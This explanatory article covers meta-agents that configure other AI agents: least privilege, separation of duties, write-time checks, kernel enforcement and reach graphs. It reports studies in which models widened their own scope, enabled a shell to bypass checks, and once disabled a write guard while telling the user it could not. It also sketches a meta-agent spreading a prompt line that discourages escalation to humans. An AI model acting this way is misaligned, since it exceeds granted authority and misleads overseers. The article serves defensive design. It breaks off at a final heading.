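# AI agents that configure other AI agents: limits on authority, audit trails and self-reinforcing changes

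## What a meta-agent is and what it can change

A meta-agent is an AI agent with authority to create, configure, modify or supervise other AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by looking up an order, running a program, sending a message or issuing a refund. At first, engineers wrote that software by hand, one agent at a time. Since about 2024, researchers have been giving more of this work to agents, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, now has a 2026 workshop on the practice called *Managing Agents that Manage Agents*. The workshop's abstract defines meta-agents as systems that "build, optimize, and supervise other agents".

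Researchers use the word "meta-agent" in different senses. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for an agent whose sole task is to modify agents and generate new ones. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (Alzahrani, 2026) uses it for the whole loop, which includes both the model that proposes changes and the code that tests, accepts and reverses them. In this broader sense, "the meta-agent accepted the change" may mean that fixed code accepted it, while in the narrower sense it means that the model approved its own proposal. The narrower sense is better suited to questions of authority because it separates the agent from the checks on it. A managed agent is one whose settings a meta-agent can change.

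### The parts of a configuration

A managed agent's configuration is the choice of model plus everything around the model that shapes its behaviour. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a pair, *a* = (*m*, *h*), where *m* is the model and *h* is the harness (its memory, tools, skills, prompts and workflows). By this definition, the agent changes if either part changes. Two agents can therefore share a model and still behave quite differently. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which changing the harness but not the model made a sixfold difference on the same benchmark.

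For an agent that answers customers' questions, one change to each part might look like this:

| Part | What it holds | A concrete change |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Standing instructions to the model | Add "offer a replacement before a refund" |
| Tools | Functions the agent can call | Enable a search of the customer's past orders |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between conversations | Store a note that one courier often delivers late |
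| Workflow | The order of steps and who does them | Drop the second agent that checks billing replies |
| Permissions | What the agent may do without asking | Raise the refund ceiling from $50 to $80 |
| Model choice | The language model underneath | Move simple questions to a cheaper model |

A team of agents has more parts to configure. Alzahrani's typed description of a team also covers the links between workers, each worker's budget, the rule that combines their answers and the steps that verify them. The parts also interact. A prompt that encourages an agent to treat one broken delivery as two claims has much the same effect as a higher refund ceiling, even though the agent's permissions are unchanged.

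### Assigning work, rewriting others, rewriting itself

Some agents direct others without changing them. Sakana AI's *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* describes a model that learned to write custom instructions for a pool of other models. For a simple factual question it queries one model, and for a hard coding problem it sets up a chain of planners, coders and verifiers. This gives it a good deal of power over a single job. But when an agent only assigns work, a bad instruction spoils only the job it was written for, because it isn't carried over to the next.

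When an agent edits another agent's prompt, every later conversation uses the new wording until somebody changes it back. The editor can be a separate program that remains unchanged, or it can edit itself. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) contrasts Meta-Harness, which uses an outside model to improve another model's harness, with a system that edits its own harness while it solves tasks.

Self-rewriting changes what a reviewer can rely on. Zong and colleagues put the difference in symbols. Let *S* be the state of the agents and their environment, τ the record of what they have done, and Ω the mechanism that turns one state into the next. With a fixed mechanism,

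*S*ₜ₊₁ = Ω(*S*ₜ, τₜ).

When the system can revise the mechanism too, a further process Γ produces a new Ω at each step:

Ωₜ₊₁ = Γₜ(*S*ₜ, Ωₜ, τₜ), and then *S*ₜ₊₁ = Ωₜ₊₁(*S*ₜ, τₜ).

Findings about how the meta-agent chose its changes in March may still hold in April if it edits only other agents, but if it edits itself, the program that was studied may no longer exist.

### How automated agent design developed

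*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) gave the field its name and usual vocabulary. It divides the problem into a search space (which agents the system can express), a search algorithm (how it explores them) and an evaluation function (how it scores them). The paper's meta-agent writes new agents as program code, so the search space in principle includes any prompt, tool use or workflow. In each iteration, the meta-agent reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea, implements it, and twice reflects on whether the design is new. The system then runs the new agent on validation tasks, lets the meta-agent repair errors up to five times, and stores the design in the archive with its score.

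That score was task performance, measured as accuracy or, on reading tasks, as the F1 score, which balances missed answers against wrong ones. Hu and colleagues mention that an evaluation function could also measure cost, latency and safety, but they told the meta-agent to maximise performance. The agents it found beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points of F1 on a reading benchmark and by 14.4% in accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) examined the same loop of sampling, evaluating and iterating, and found that a meta-agent given the full archive of previous designs did worse than one that ignored them. Results improved when the meta-agent used an evolutionary selection of earlier designs.

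GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is a prompt optimiser with a much smaller search space, because it edits only prompts and leaves the model's weights and the workflow alone. It runs the current system on a small batch of tasks and collects both a numeric score and written feedback, such as a compiler's error message. A language model uses this record to identify which instructions helped or hurt, then rewrites one prompt. If the average score on the batch rises, GEPA adds the new prompt to its pool of candidates; otherwise it discards it. The edits can be large. One prompt grew from a single line asking for a search query to most of a page, with lessons from earlier failures and a worked example. Across six tasks, GEPA beat a reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts the model's weights, by 6% on average and with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. GEPA is a meta-agent only in a loose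 sense, since a fixed procedure determines what information the rewriting model receives.

Meta-Harness removed that restriction. Lee and colleagues gave a coding agent (Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6) a folder with the source code, scores and full execution records of every earlier harness, and let it decide what to read. The objective has a compact form:

*H*\* = arg max over *H* of E[*r*(τ, *x*)],

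where *H* is a harness, *x* a task, τ the record of the model's attempt at it and *r* the reward for that attempt. The search looks for the harness with the highest average reward, and anything that *r* leaves out has no weight in it. The coding agent rewrites prompting, retrieval, memory and orchestration around a frozen model. Written instructions set out which files it may and may not modify, and a typical run tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

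The median harness reached 34.6% accuracy on text classification when the agent could read only code and scores, and 50.0% when it could also read the execution records. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. A meta-agent of this kind works well partly because it can read nearly everything, which in a customer-service department would include customers' conversations. *HERO* (2026) later ran Meta-Harness on four other benchmarks with a different proposing model, GPT-5, and added the sensible default of keeping the original harness if no candidate scored better.

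The system in *Hyperagents* allows the broadest changes. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that rewrites its own code, by making the procedure for generating improvements editable too. Zhang and colleagues combine a task agent and a meta-agent in one program and give the meta-agent a single instruction, to "modify any part of the codebase" at a given location. Versions with higher task scores are more likely to become parents of new ones. On held-out robotics tasks, where the agent designs the reward for training a simulated robot, the median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. When the researchers kept the meta-agent fixed and let it change only other agents, the score reached 0.213. On predicting whether conferences accepted papers, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.710, but this overstates the improvement because the first agent scored zero for giving its answers in the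 wrong format.

The instruction to change "any part" was nearly unlimited, but the meta-agent could not change the evaluator, the task data, the underlying model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the choice of parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to prevent gaming of the evaluation and to keep runs comparable. Software outside the meta-agent's control enforced the limits. In Meta's code for the system, a script runs after the meta-agent has finished, undoes any changes to the evaluation folder and saves the remaining edits.

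All of these experiments search for designs that do better on benchmarks. None has one agent managing a working department of other agents, and the *Hyperagents* results come from a system that edits itself. The loop carries over to the managerial case, as does the dependence of every accepted edit on a score. The benchmark gains tell us little about how a managing agent would behave in a system that serves customers.

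### Forty agents and one objective

As an example of the managerial case, suppose a company runs 40 customer-service agents and one meta-agent manages them all. The meta-agent may edit only their prompts, tools and refund ceilings (the largest refund an agent may pay without asking a person). It may not edit its own configuration. It proposes 120 changes a week, an average of three per agent.

The NeurIPS workshop's abstract raises the concern that "a misaligned objective can propagate to every sub-agent", but reports no measurement of it. In the example, this could happen if the company scored the meta-agent by the share of conversations that end without a human colleague stepping in. Better answers would raise that share, but so would a line in the prompt that makes it tiresome to ask for a person. A human author who wrote such a line into one prompt would damage one agent, whereas a meta-agent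 that found the line raised the score would have reason to put it into all 40 prompts. Each managed agent would then be following its instructions correctly.

Least privilege is an old principle of security and administration under which each actor holds only the permissions its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) counts it among the classical principles and describes authority as passing from a human user to the organisation that runs the system, then to an orchestrating agent, its sub-agents and finally the tools. In a well-formed system, authority can only shrink on the way down. In the example, a service agent needs to pay refunds up to its ceiling. The meta-agent needs to edit ceilings within some range, but it doesn't need the payment tool.

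An agent's needs also change, so a permission that once fitted its task may become too wide. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's authority can become inappropriate even when the agent itself stays the same, for instance because a security control has failed or because conditions have moved outside those in which the agent was evaluated. The principle is harder to apply to a meta-agent than to an ordinary agent, since part of a meta-agent's task is to edit permissions. The default mode of *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a working system for scientific computing, requires a person's consent before an agent writes to its own configuration, because such a write could widen the agent's limits.

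Separation of duties is the rule that no single actor may both propose and approve a consequential change. In bookkeeping, for example, the clerk who enters an invoice does not sign the payment. Alzahrani's design comes close to applying this rule to meta-agents. A language model proposes edits from a closed list, but it cannot edit the code that tests, authorises and reverses them. Fixed code can make only part of the approval decision, however. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) separates the conditions that a software change must satisfy from the question of who may accept the remaining risk. A test can establish that a new refund ceiling costs less than a set amount on past cases, but someone with the authority to answer for the remaining risk must decide whether the company should accept it.

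### One change from proposal to effect

One of the week's 120 changes, again with invented figures, concerns agent 17, whose ceiling is $50. The meta-agent reads last week's conversations and finds that agent 17 passed 31 claims for damaged parcels to human staff, most of them for between $50 and $80. It drafts a change raising the ceiling to $80 and attaches its reasons. Alzahrani requires every such proposal to include, besides the edit itself, a hypothesis, the mechanism by which the edit should help, and the way it might fail. Here the likely failure is that customers learn to claim $79, just under the new ceiling.

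When the meta-agent tries to save the draft, code outside the model compares it with the company's limits. No ceiling may exceed $100, so the draft passes. The company then runs agent 17's old and new configurations on the same past claims, so that a week of easier claims isn't mistaken for an improvement. The new configuration settles more claims and pays out somewhat more money. A supervisor in the refunds team, who had no part in drafting the change, reads the comparison and approves it.

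For two weeks, the new ceiling applies to one in ten of agent 17's conversations, while the old configuration handles the rest. Alzahrani's loop has a similar trial stage, with limited authority and conditions for reversal set beforehand, but he ran it only in simulation. Nothing goes wrong in agent 17's trial, and $80 becomes the ceiling for all of its work.

The next morning a customer reports a broken $70 lamp, and agent 17 refunds it within a minute. Neither a person nor the meta-agent considers the refund; the meta-agent's part ended when the refund ceiling changed. The log records the conversation as a claim settled without human help. On Friday the meta-agent reads the log and starts on next week's proposals.

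## Setting limits and enforcing them when a change is saved

Agent 17's new refund ceiling of $80 passed the check when it was saved because the company had already capped refund ceilings at $100. Code can easily compare two dollar amounts, but most settings have no such numeric limit. Before a meta-agent starts work, somebody therefore has to decide which settings it may change and what will stop it from changing the rest.

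### Three classes of setting

*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (Hossain and Mahmud, 2026) begins with an incident in which a user wanted a new file in their home directory, where the agent did not have permission to write. The agent added the directory to its own list of writable locations and then created the file. After that, it could write anywhere in the home directory.

Hossain and Mahmud responded by sorting settings by their effect. Capability settings determine what an agent can do, such as which tools it has and when it runs. Scope settings determine where it may act and who may reach it: the directories it can write to, the people who may send it messages, and the network address at which it accepts requests. Enforcement settings, which they call "gate" fields, control the checks on the agent, such as a list of forbidden commands. Under their rule, an agent may change its own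 capability settings but no scope or enforcement settings. Otherwise, for example, an agent might add someone to its list of permitted senders because a message told it to, even though the list is meant to limit whose messages it reads.

*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) uses a different classification. It is a position paper, without measurements, about assistants that can inspect and change the software around them. It ranks their autonomy from level 0, where the assistant sees only the current conversation, to level 5, where it carries out many steps on its own. At level 4, the assistant makes changes that a person confirms. The paper adds an S for "self" when agents change their own configuration, so 4S means a confirmed change and 5S a lasting change that the agent makes autonomously.

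The risk of a change depends on its target as well as its level. Kunkel and Doosthosseini distinguish four kinds of target: behavioural settings (such as verbosity), state (memory), capability (tools and network access) and authority (permissions, approval rules and the sandbox, which limits what a program can access). Confirmed changes to verbosity and to an approval rule both count as 4S, but only the change to the approval rule can let later changes through unconfirmed. They hold that an agent may not approve changes to its own authority at any level. It may draft one, but a person or separate policy software should apply it.

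The two schemes treat approval rules the same way but differ on tools. Hossain and Mahmud let an agent switch on any tool, whereas Kunkel and Doosthosseini want an audit trail, a dry run and a way to undo the change for each new one. The lighter rule is enough for a tool that looks up opening hours, but not for a shell, which lets an agent run any command on the computer. Hossain and Mahmud identify the shell as the gap in their protection in their own study.

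Both papers address an agent that configures itself. A rule against approving changes to one's own authority would, read literally, let a meta-agent approve its own proposal to loosen agent 17's limits, because that change doesn't affect the meta-agent's authority. Separation of duties closes this gap by requiring someone other than the drafter to approve each change, whichever agent it concerns.

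*Exo* (2026) draws the boundary through the program's code instead of a list of settings. Its protected layer holds the durable history, the privileged resources and the sandboxes. The agent may rewrite everything above that layer, including its tools and its own procedure for making improvements, while a guardian controls when new code becomes active. This gives an agent far more freedom than Hossain and Mahmud's rule does. It also depends more on putting the boundary in the right place, because the agent can edit any limit above it.

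### Who proposes and who approves

The company with 40 customer-service agents might use the three classes to divide authority as follows. The company and the roles are fictional.

| Setting | Class | Who may propose | Who may approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of a service agent's prompt | Capability | Meta-agent | Supervisor of that agent's team |
| A tool on the company's approved list | Capability | Meta-agent | Supervisor of that agent's team |
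| Any other tool, such as a shell | Capability, but handled as enforcement | Engineer | Security lead |
| Whose orders an agent can look up | Scope | Team supervisor | Security lead |
| Who may send an agent instructions | Scope | Team supervisor | Security lead |
| A higher refund ceiling, up to $100 | Enforcement | Meta-agent | Supervisor in the refunds team |
| A lower refund ceiling | Enforcement | Meta-agent | Nobody beforehand; the refunds supervisor receives a notice |
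| The $100 limit on all ceilings | Enforcement | Head of refunds | Finance director |
| The list of settings the meta-agent may edit | Enforcement | Engineer | Security lead and head of refunds |

The refund ceiling is an approval rule, and therefore an enforcement setting, because it sets how much an agent may pay without asking a person. It can be mistaken for a capability setting, which would limit how much the agent can pay at all. Under Hossain and Mahmud's rule, an agent could not change the ceiling at all. The company can be less strict because a person approves each increase and the meta-agent cannot change the $100 limit. Large organisations often layer their limits this way. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software around language models, describes settings for the user, the project and the organisation. The organisation's settings include cost ceilings and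 data rules that no project can override.

Increases in an agent's authority need stricter approval than decreases. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for organisations that run many agents, requires a proposer and two further signatures before a policy change widens anyone's authority. One person can narrow authority with immediate effect, and the others are told afterwards. The justification is that a refusal creates no new security risk. It can still cause other problems. If the meta-agent lowered all 40 ceilings to $5 one evening, the human staff would face a long queue of claims the next morning, so the notice has to be prompt.

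The limits in the table are weakest for prompts. New wording can have the same effect as a higher ceiling, as in the example of the broken delivery that counts as two claims, and code that checks which setting has changed will not detect this. The company therefore also needs a limit in the payment tool. If the tool cannot pay more than $100 on any one order, rewording the prompt cannot raise that limit.

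The division of authority also depends on software that can tell the meta-agent from the people. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) proposes calling every function that changes settings once with a person's credential and once with an agent's, and checking that only the person's call succeeds. In the example, the meta-agent would hold a credential for proposing changes to prompts, approved tools and refund ceilings, and every other function would reject that credential. Joshi also wants any standing permission, such as a user's "always allow", kept in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode. His rules come from building one harness and trying ten others. He graded his own work, though he did report that his harness broke its own rule that fixed refusals come before every other decision.

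### Prohibitions in a prompt and a check in code

A company could tell the meta-agent in its prompt which settings to leave alone. Hossain and Mahmud compared that approach with a write-time check, code outside the model that rejects a forbidden change when the agent tries to save it. They used Dispach, a program for running agents, each described in a single file. A configuration tool lets the agent change entries in its file and saves every valid change without asking the user.

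The check is inside that tool and protects six fields: the writable directories, the permitted senders, the network address, the source of the token that identifies callers, the list of forbidden commands, and a guard on writes after the agent has read untrusted text. The tool also rejects changes to any field that isn't on its list of changeable fields, so when a developer adds a new field to Dispach, the tool can't change it until somebody adds it to that list.

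The researchers wrote eighteen requests, each giving the agent permission to change its settings. Six asked for an outcome without naming a protected field. In one, the owner wanted to reach the agent from a laptop on the same wifi, and the shortest way was to move the agent to a network address that other machines can reach. Another six explicitly named the change. The last six were controls, legitimate changes to capability settings that should succeed.

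Each request ran under six conditions, or arms. One arm had no protection. Three relied on a prompt alone, which forbade changes to the six fields by name, forbade the six effects without naming a field, or combined both texts. The last two arms had the check active, one with neutral tool descriptions that don't mention it and the other with Dispach's real descriptions, which list the protected fields. Before calling any model, the test program confirmed that each protected value could be written to the file with the check switched off, so that a broken field would not be mistaken for restraint by the model.

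For every case, Hossain and Mahmud recorded whether the model tried to save a protected value and whether the value was in the file at the end of the turn. They checked the tool's input and the file, and ignored the model's account of its actions. In one case the model switched off the write guard and then told the user that it could not do so.

The study's frontier model, gpt-5.6-luna, received each of the twelve protected requests six times in most arms, for 72 cases per arm. It received each request only three times with the combined prompt, and the last arm is missing one case because of an error.

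| Protection | Requests for an outcome: tried / saved | Requests naming the change: tried / saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 / 8 of 36 | 17 / 17 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the fields | 10 / 10 of 36 | 0 / 0 of 36 |
| Prompt naming the effects | 0 / 0 of 36 | 19 / 19 of 36 |
| Both prompts | 3 / 3 of 18 | 1 / 1 of 18 |
| Check, neutral tool descriptions | 3 / 0 of 36 | 23 / 0 of 36 |
| Check, real tool descriptions | 0 / 0 of 35 | 25 / 0 of 36 |

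Without protection, the model saved a protected value in 25 of 72 cases, or 35%. In ten of the 25, that value was the network address. The model changed the address in five of six passes of the wifi request, although nothing in that request concerns addresses. Hossain and Mahmud interpret the changes made in response to requests for an outcome as compliance, not initiative, because each did what the user had literally asked for and widening a limit was the shortest way to do it. The incident that prompted the study did not recur in 24 passes of the request for a file. A much smaller model, llama3.2:3b, saved a protected value in 7 of 12 cases.

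Each prompt worked only against requests that used its own vocabulary. The prompt that named fields stopped every request that used those names. When users asked for an outcome instead, the model saved protected values in 10 of 36 cases, compared with 8 of 36 with no protection. The prompt that named effects stopped every request for an outcome, but the model still saved 19 of the 36 changes that users requested by field name. With both texts in place, the model saved protected values in 4 of 36 cases, compared with 12 of 36 without protection in the same run. Hossain and Mahmud conclude that the model matches the prohibition against the words of the request and not against the effect of the change. A company that tests its prohibition only with requests in the same words will therefore miss this failure.

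A meta-agent's objective resembles a request for an outcome. For example, "Reduce the share of conversations that human staff have to take over" doesn't specify any setting. A prompt that lists forbidden settings would probably do little to constrain an agent with such an objective, though nobody has tested this.

With the check active, the two models tried to save a protected value in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded. The check did not noticeably interfere with legitimate work. In the frontier model's control cases, the intended change reached the file in 22 of 35 and 20 of 32 cases with the check, and in 21 of 36 without protection. These low rates are unrelated to the check. One control failed in all 24 passes without protection because the model looked for a scheduling tool and overlooked the setting it had already seen.

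### Counting attempts beside outcomes

The number of attempts matters because two different things can produce a zero. In symbols,

P(saved) = P(tried) × P(saved | tried).

A test that looks only at the file measures the left-hand side. If the model never tries, the result is zero whatever the check does, and the last factor, which describes the check, is undefined. Dispach came with an earlier test of this kind, in which the agent read six hostile web pages. Three runs on two models ended with no harmful action in any of the six cases, but the models never attempted one, so the runs did not test the safeguard.

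In a similar cell of the table above, the frontier model, given the real tool descriptions, saved nothing on the 35 requests for an outcome. It also attempted nothing, so those cases don't test the check. The evidence comes from the requests that named the change, where all 25 of the model's attempts failed. Hossain and Mahmud add that the zero follows from the code and that the actual measurement is the 65 attempts, which show that models on ordinary errands do run into the limit.

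The study is small. It tested two main models, neither with a reasoning mode, and repeated only the frontier model's runs. A pilot on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave results in the same direction, with 15 attempts and no successes in 24 cases, but it covered each request only once. Each type of request has six wordings, and repeated passes of one wording tend to agree, so the 36 cases in a cell provide about as much information as six independent ones. A defect in how Dispach ordered its messages also affected every run after the first call to the model.

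The study includes no experiment with several agents. Its 35% figure is for agents that changed themselves in response to a user's request, and there is no good reason to expect the same rate from a meta-agent that works from last week's logs. The check carries over better, because code that compares a proposed value with a limit works the same way whether the value belongs to the agent that proposed it or to one of 40 others. But the check has to run before a change to any of the 40 agents' files is saved.

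### Why a shell defeats the check

The write-time check runs only when an agent changes settings through one particular tool. Because the settings are stored in a file, an agent with a shell can edit them directly and bypass the check. Hossain and Mahmud say that a company relying on their check must not give the agent a shell.

They found no other way around it. They tried seventeen changes through the tool by hand, using odd spellings and protected fields inside larger blocks. The tool refused nine and saved eight, none of which widened a limit. They also gave the frontier model requests designed to find gaps, such as a second message calling the refusal unacceptable. The model tried to save a protected value in 33 of 98 cases and failed each time. But the shell is a tool, and enabling a tool is a capability change that the rule allows. In all five valid passes of a request to stop being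 denied, the frontier model added a rule permitting the shell. The small model enabled the shell in 5 of 17 cases without looking for a loophole, because it switched on every tool it could name.

Sorting settings by effect therefore has to account for a tool's indirect effects. Kunkel and Doosthosseini likewise conclude that a file editor or shell bypasses all the typed settings and confirmations, so the settings that govern authority belong where the agent cannot write. Joshi's test for standing permissions applies this by trying to write to the permissions file from every file tool and from a sandboxed shell, in every mode. The test passes only if every attempt fails.

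The operating system can enforce such a limit more thoroughly than a tool can. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places the rules in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where they apply to an agent's commands and to any programs those commands start. The agent cannot change rules loaded before it starts. It can add its own rules later, but these can only tighten the ones it inherited. Zheng and colleagues report that, on a benchmark built from real software projects' instructions for agents, this approach resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as the alternatives they tested, including filters on prompts and on tool calls. It slowed agents' work by 1.9%.

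A rule of this kind on the configuration files would also restrict a meta-agent with a shell. It would have to name the files rather than the commands, because a rule that forbids one program doesn't stop another program that does the same thing. ActPlane can block the meta-agent's processes from agent 17's settings, but it cannot check the values in a file, such as whether a ceiling is $80 or $800. The company still needs the write-time check for that, run as a separate service with sole permission to write to the files.

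The protection has to cover the managed agents too. Willison (2025) reported in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* that security researchers have shown that one agent can loosen another's limits through configuration files on a computer they share. In the example, neither the service agents nor the meta-agent needs a shell, so the simplest precaution is to leave the shell off the list of approved tools.

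### The cost of refusing the owner

Dispach's check rejects a protected change even when the owner asks for it in conversation. The tool receives only the proposed value, which doesn't show whether the request came from the owner or from a stranger whose message the agent has just read. To widen a limit, the owner has to edit the file directly.

This is inconvenient for owners. The owner in the wifi example asked for something reasonable, said that the agent could change its settings, and still did not get it. For five of the six fields, the check also refuses changes that would narrow the limit, because it cannot always tell a narrower value from a wider one. An owner who urgently wants to block a sender therefore can't do so by telling the agent. Hossain and Mahmud did not measure how often owners run into this or how much it hinders them, since all their controls were capability changes.

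An agent could instead try to recognise the owner. In Joshi's design, messages that a person types carry a mark, and a turn counts as attended only if a marked message started it. He classes this rule as reasoned but not fully tested. He also accepts that text from other agents can arrive during an attended turn and be treated as attended too. This weakness is more serious for a meta-agent, because much of its work is reading text from other agents and their customers.

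The benefits of the refusal outweigh its drawbacks for scope and enforcement settings, provided that the owner has a convenient way to make the change without the model. A settings page behind the owner's own login would serve the same purpose as editing a file and be more convenient. It would also fit Kunkel and Doosthosseini's demand that a person or separate software apply such changes. If the head of refunds wants a limit of $150 for the holidays, she proposes it on that page, and the finance director approves it there. This might happen a few times a year. Narrowing a numeric limit could be easier still, since code can check that $40 is less than $50 even if it can't compare two lists of forbidden commands.

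Joshi argues that a refusal should name its source and say that nothing has changed, because a bare "denied" invites the model to look for a way around it. He leaves open whether this wording discourages models from trying again, but it does help the user. Dispach's refusals give their reasons, and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed them on in its answer to the wifi request: "It treats binding to a reachable address as your decision, so I stopped there."

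### Authority that expands and contracts under a ceiling

Fixed limits also don't adjust when needs change. Agent 17 may need a limit of $80 in December, when more parcels break, and only $50 in May. Setting every limit for the busiest month gives agents too much authority for the rest of the year, while setting them for a quiet month sends too many claims to staff in busier months. The company can instead allow limits to change, as long as they stay below a maximum that the agents cannot change.

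*AgentBetta* (Babu, 2026) describes a controller that does this for a single agent, task by task. It represents the configuration as

*X* = (*M*, *C*, *T*, *P*, Mem, *R*, τ, *I*),

that is, the model, the context it sees, its tools, its permissions, its memory, its budget, its limits on time and turns (τ), and its limits on outside interaction. The agent starts a task with a small configuration. If a verifier rejects the result, the controller diagnoses which part was insufficient and enlarges only that part, leaving the others as they were. An external policy bounds every such step. The controller can add context or an admissible tool by itself, but when the missing part is a permission, it may only write the narrowest request that would cover the failed operation. The permission takes effect if an outside mechanism grants it.

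After a task succeeds, the controller can test whether the agent had more than it needed by reducing one part of the configuration and running the task again. It keeps the reduction only if the result still passes. Because the test repeats the task, Babu restricts it to sandboxes and other settings where repetition does no harm. Refund claims suit the method because a company can replay last month's claims under a lower ceiling without issuing any refunds.

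On 58 test tasks, AgentBetta completed 53, and a configuration with everything switched on completed 54. The median AgentBetta run used no tools and 8,000 characters of context, compared with five tools and 64,000 characters for the full configuration. A small configuration that never expanded completed 4. These tasks ran against a deterministic stand-in for a language model, so they test the controller's logic but are weak evidence about real agents. With real models the results were mixed. In a small pilot on software repairs, AgentBetta succeeded in 6% of its runs, while an agent built for that work succeeded in 75%.

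The evidence about contraction is weaker than it first appears. Babu reports that 1,350 of 2,393 trial reductions, or 56.41%, left the result intact. His breakdown by type gives a different total of 1,701, or 71%, made up of 1,389 successful reductions for the choice of model, 234 for context and 78 for tools. By either count, most of the successes were switches to a cheaper model. None of the trials reduced a permission, although permissions are what a company would most want to reduce. Babu also reports no unauthorised permissions and no successful forbidden operations, but he gives no count of attempts alongside those figures. All the agents in his comparisons ran behind the same enforcement layer, so, as he acknowledges, that result can't be credited to AgentBetta.

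*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) supplies the general rule behind such designs. When a user grants authority, the grant fixes a ceiling *B*, which is the set of effects that the agent may ever cause under it. If the system later proposes a set of active permissions, the agent receives only the part that lies within the ceiling:

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜᵖʳᵒᵖ ∩ *B*.

Active authority may shrink at any time. It may grow only on evidence, and no amount of evidence raises *B*; that takes a new grant from the user. Zhang and Zhang then prove that a changing agent can't exceed the ceiling. Let Eff be the effects that an action really has and Req the effects that the monitor has verified before allowing it. Then

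Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ *P*ₜ ⊆ *B*.

The proof holds only if the monitor detects every protected action and never underestimates its effects, delegated authority stays within a ceiling the user has set, and the agent cannot alter the monitor. The last condition fails if the monitor reads its limits from the settings file and the agent has a shell that can rewrite that file. Zhang and Zhang present a formal model but have not measured how such a system performs.

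Their model also covers changes to the agent that holds a grant, which a ceiling alone would miss. The refunds supervisor approved $80 for agent 17 as it was that week, but the ceiling would stay at $80 even if the meta-agent then rewrote the agent's prompt. Each grant should therefore list the kinds of change that leave it in force, and any other change should suspend it. The company would have to draw up this list carefully, because the meta-agent makes an average of three proposals per agent each week. Supervisors would spend their time renewing approvals if every edit suspended the grant. If no edit did, an approval given in March would still apply in the autumn, however much agent 17 had changed.

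The source of the evidence for an increase also matters. The meta-agent argued for $80 because agent 17 had passed 31 claims to human staff, but agent 17's own conduct partly determines that number. Zhang and Zhang point out that if an agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, only the ceiling is a dependable guarantee. They regard the choice of ceiling as an unsolved policy problem, because a high one protects little and a low one interrupts useful work. A $100 ceiling is therefore sensible for the company only if it could afford to have all 40 agents paying refunds of up to $100 tomorrow.

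## Tracing what the meta-agent can reach through others

The limits described so far cover what the meta-agent changes directly. A list of its own permissions understates its power, because every agent it edits also has permissions, and some of those agents set other agents' permissions.

Suppose one of the company's 40 service agents, agent A, also approves other agents' requests for access to company records. Agent B prepares staffing reports for the personnel department and can read payroll data only after A approves its request. The meta-agent may edit A's prompt, but it can't read payroll data, approve requests or change anything about B.

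If these requests delay A's conversations with customers, the meta-agent might add the line "Approve requests for reports without further questions" to A's prompt. The next time B asks for payroll data, A gives it access, and no agent has exceeded its permissions.

### Drawing the reach as a graph

To find such routes, the company can draw an arrow from *x* to *y* whenever *x* can change what *y* does or may do, and from each agent to the records it can read. In the example this gives

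meta-agent → agent A → agent B → payroll data.

The calculation starts with the meta-agent alone and keeps adding whatever the arrows lead to. If *R*ₖ is the set reached after *k* steps, then

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ ∪ {*y* : *x* → *y* for some *x* in *R*ₖ},

and the calculation stops when a step adds nothing.

| Step | Newly reached | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Meta-agent | Starting point |
| 1 | Agent A | The meta-agent can edit A's prompt |
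| 2 | Agent B | A approves B's requests |
| 3 | Payroll data | B can read it after A's approval |
| 4 | Nothing | No arrows lead further |

An ordinary review of the meta-agent's permissions ends at step 1. The graph also extends backwards from the meta-agent, which reads the service agents' logs. Customers write much of the text in those logs, so a chain of five arrows leads from a customer through agent 17 to the payroll data.

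This is a worst case, since an arrow marks any possible influence, however unlikely. The company can also remove arrows. If code decides who may see payroll data, A's prompt no longer affects access, and the route through A disappears. Taking A off the list of agents the meta-agent may edit has the same effect and is simpler. Prompt wording normally counts as a capability setting, but A's prompt determines whom A lets in, so the company should treat it as an enforcement setting.

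### Influence through a person

Some of the paths through which an agent can affect other systems run through people. In March 2026, The Information reported, based on internal messages and an incident report, that an AI agent had set off a major security alert at Meta. A software engineer had used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

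Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. According to Futurism, engineers then had access to company and user data they weren't authorized to see for almost two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". In Meta's view, the engineer who acted on the answer should have known better or made other checks.

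Meta's description of the agent's part may be accurate, and it explains why a permission review would have missed the danger. The agent didn't need permission to change who could see the data, because someone with that permission read its advice.

The agent at Meta did not manage other agents, so the incident is not evidence of how a meta-agent would behave. But the same route exists in the example company, where a supervisor in the refunds team reads the meta-agent's reasons before approving a higher ceiling. The supervisor therefore belongs in the graph, with an arrow from the meta-agent. A check on the change itself would help no matter who proposed it. Code that refuses to open user data to people without clearance works equally well whether the bad advice came from an agent or a colleague.

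### Why no general test exists

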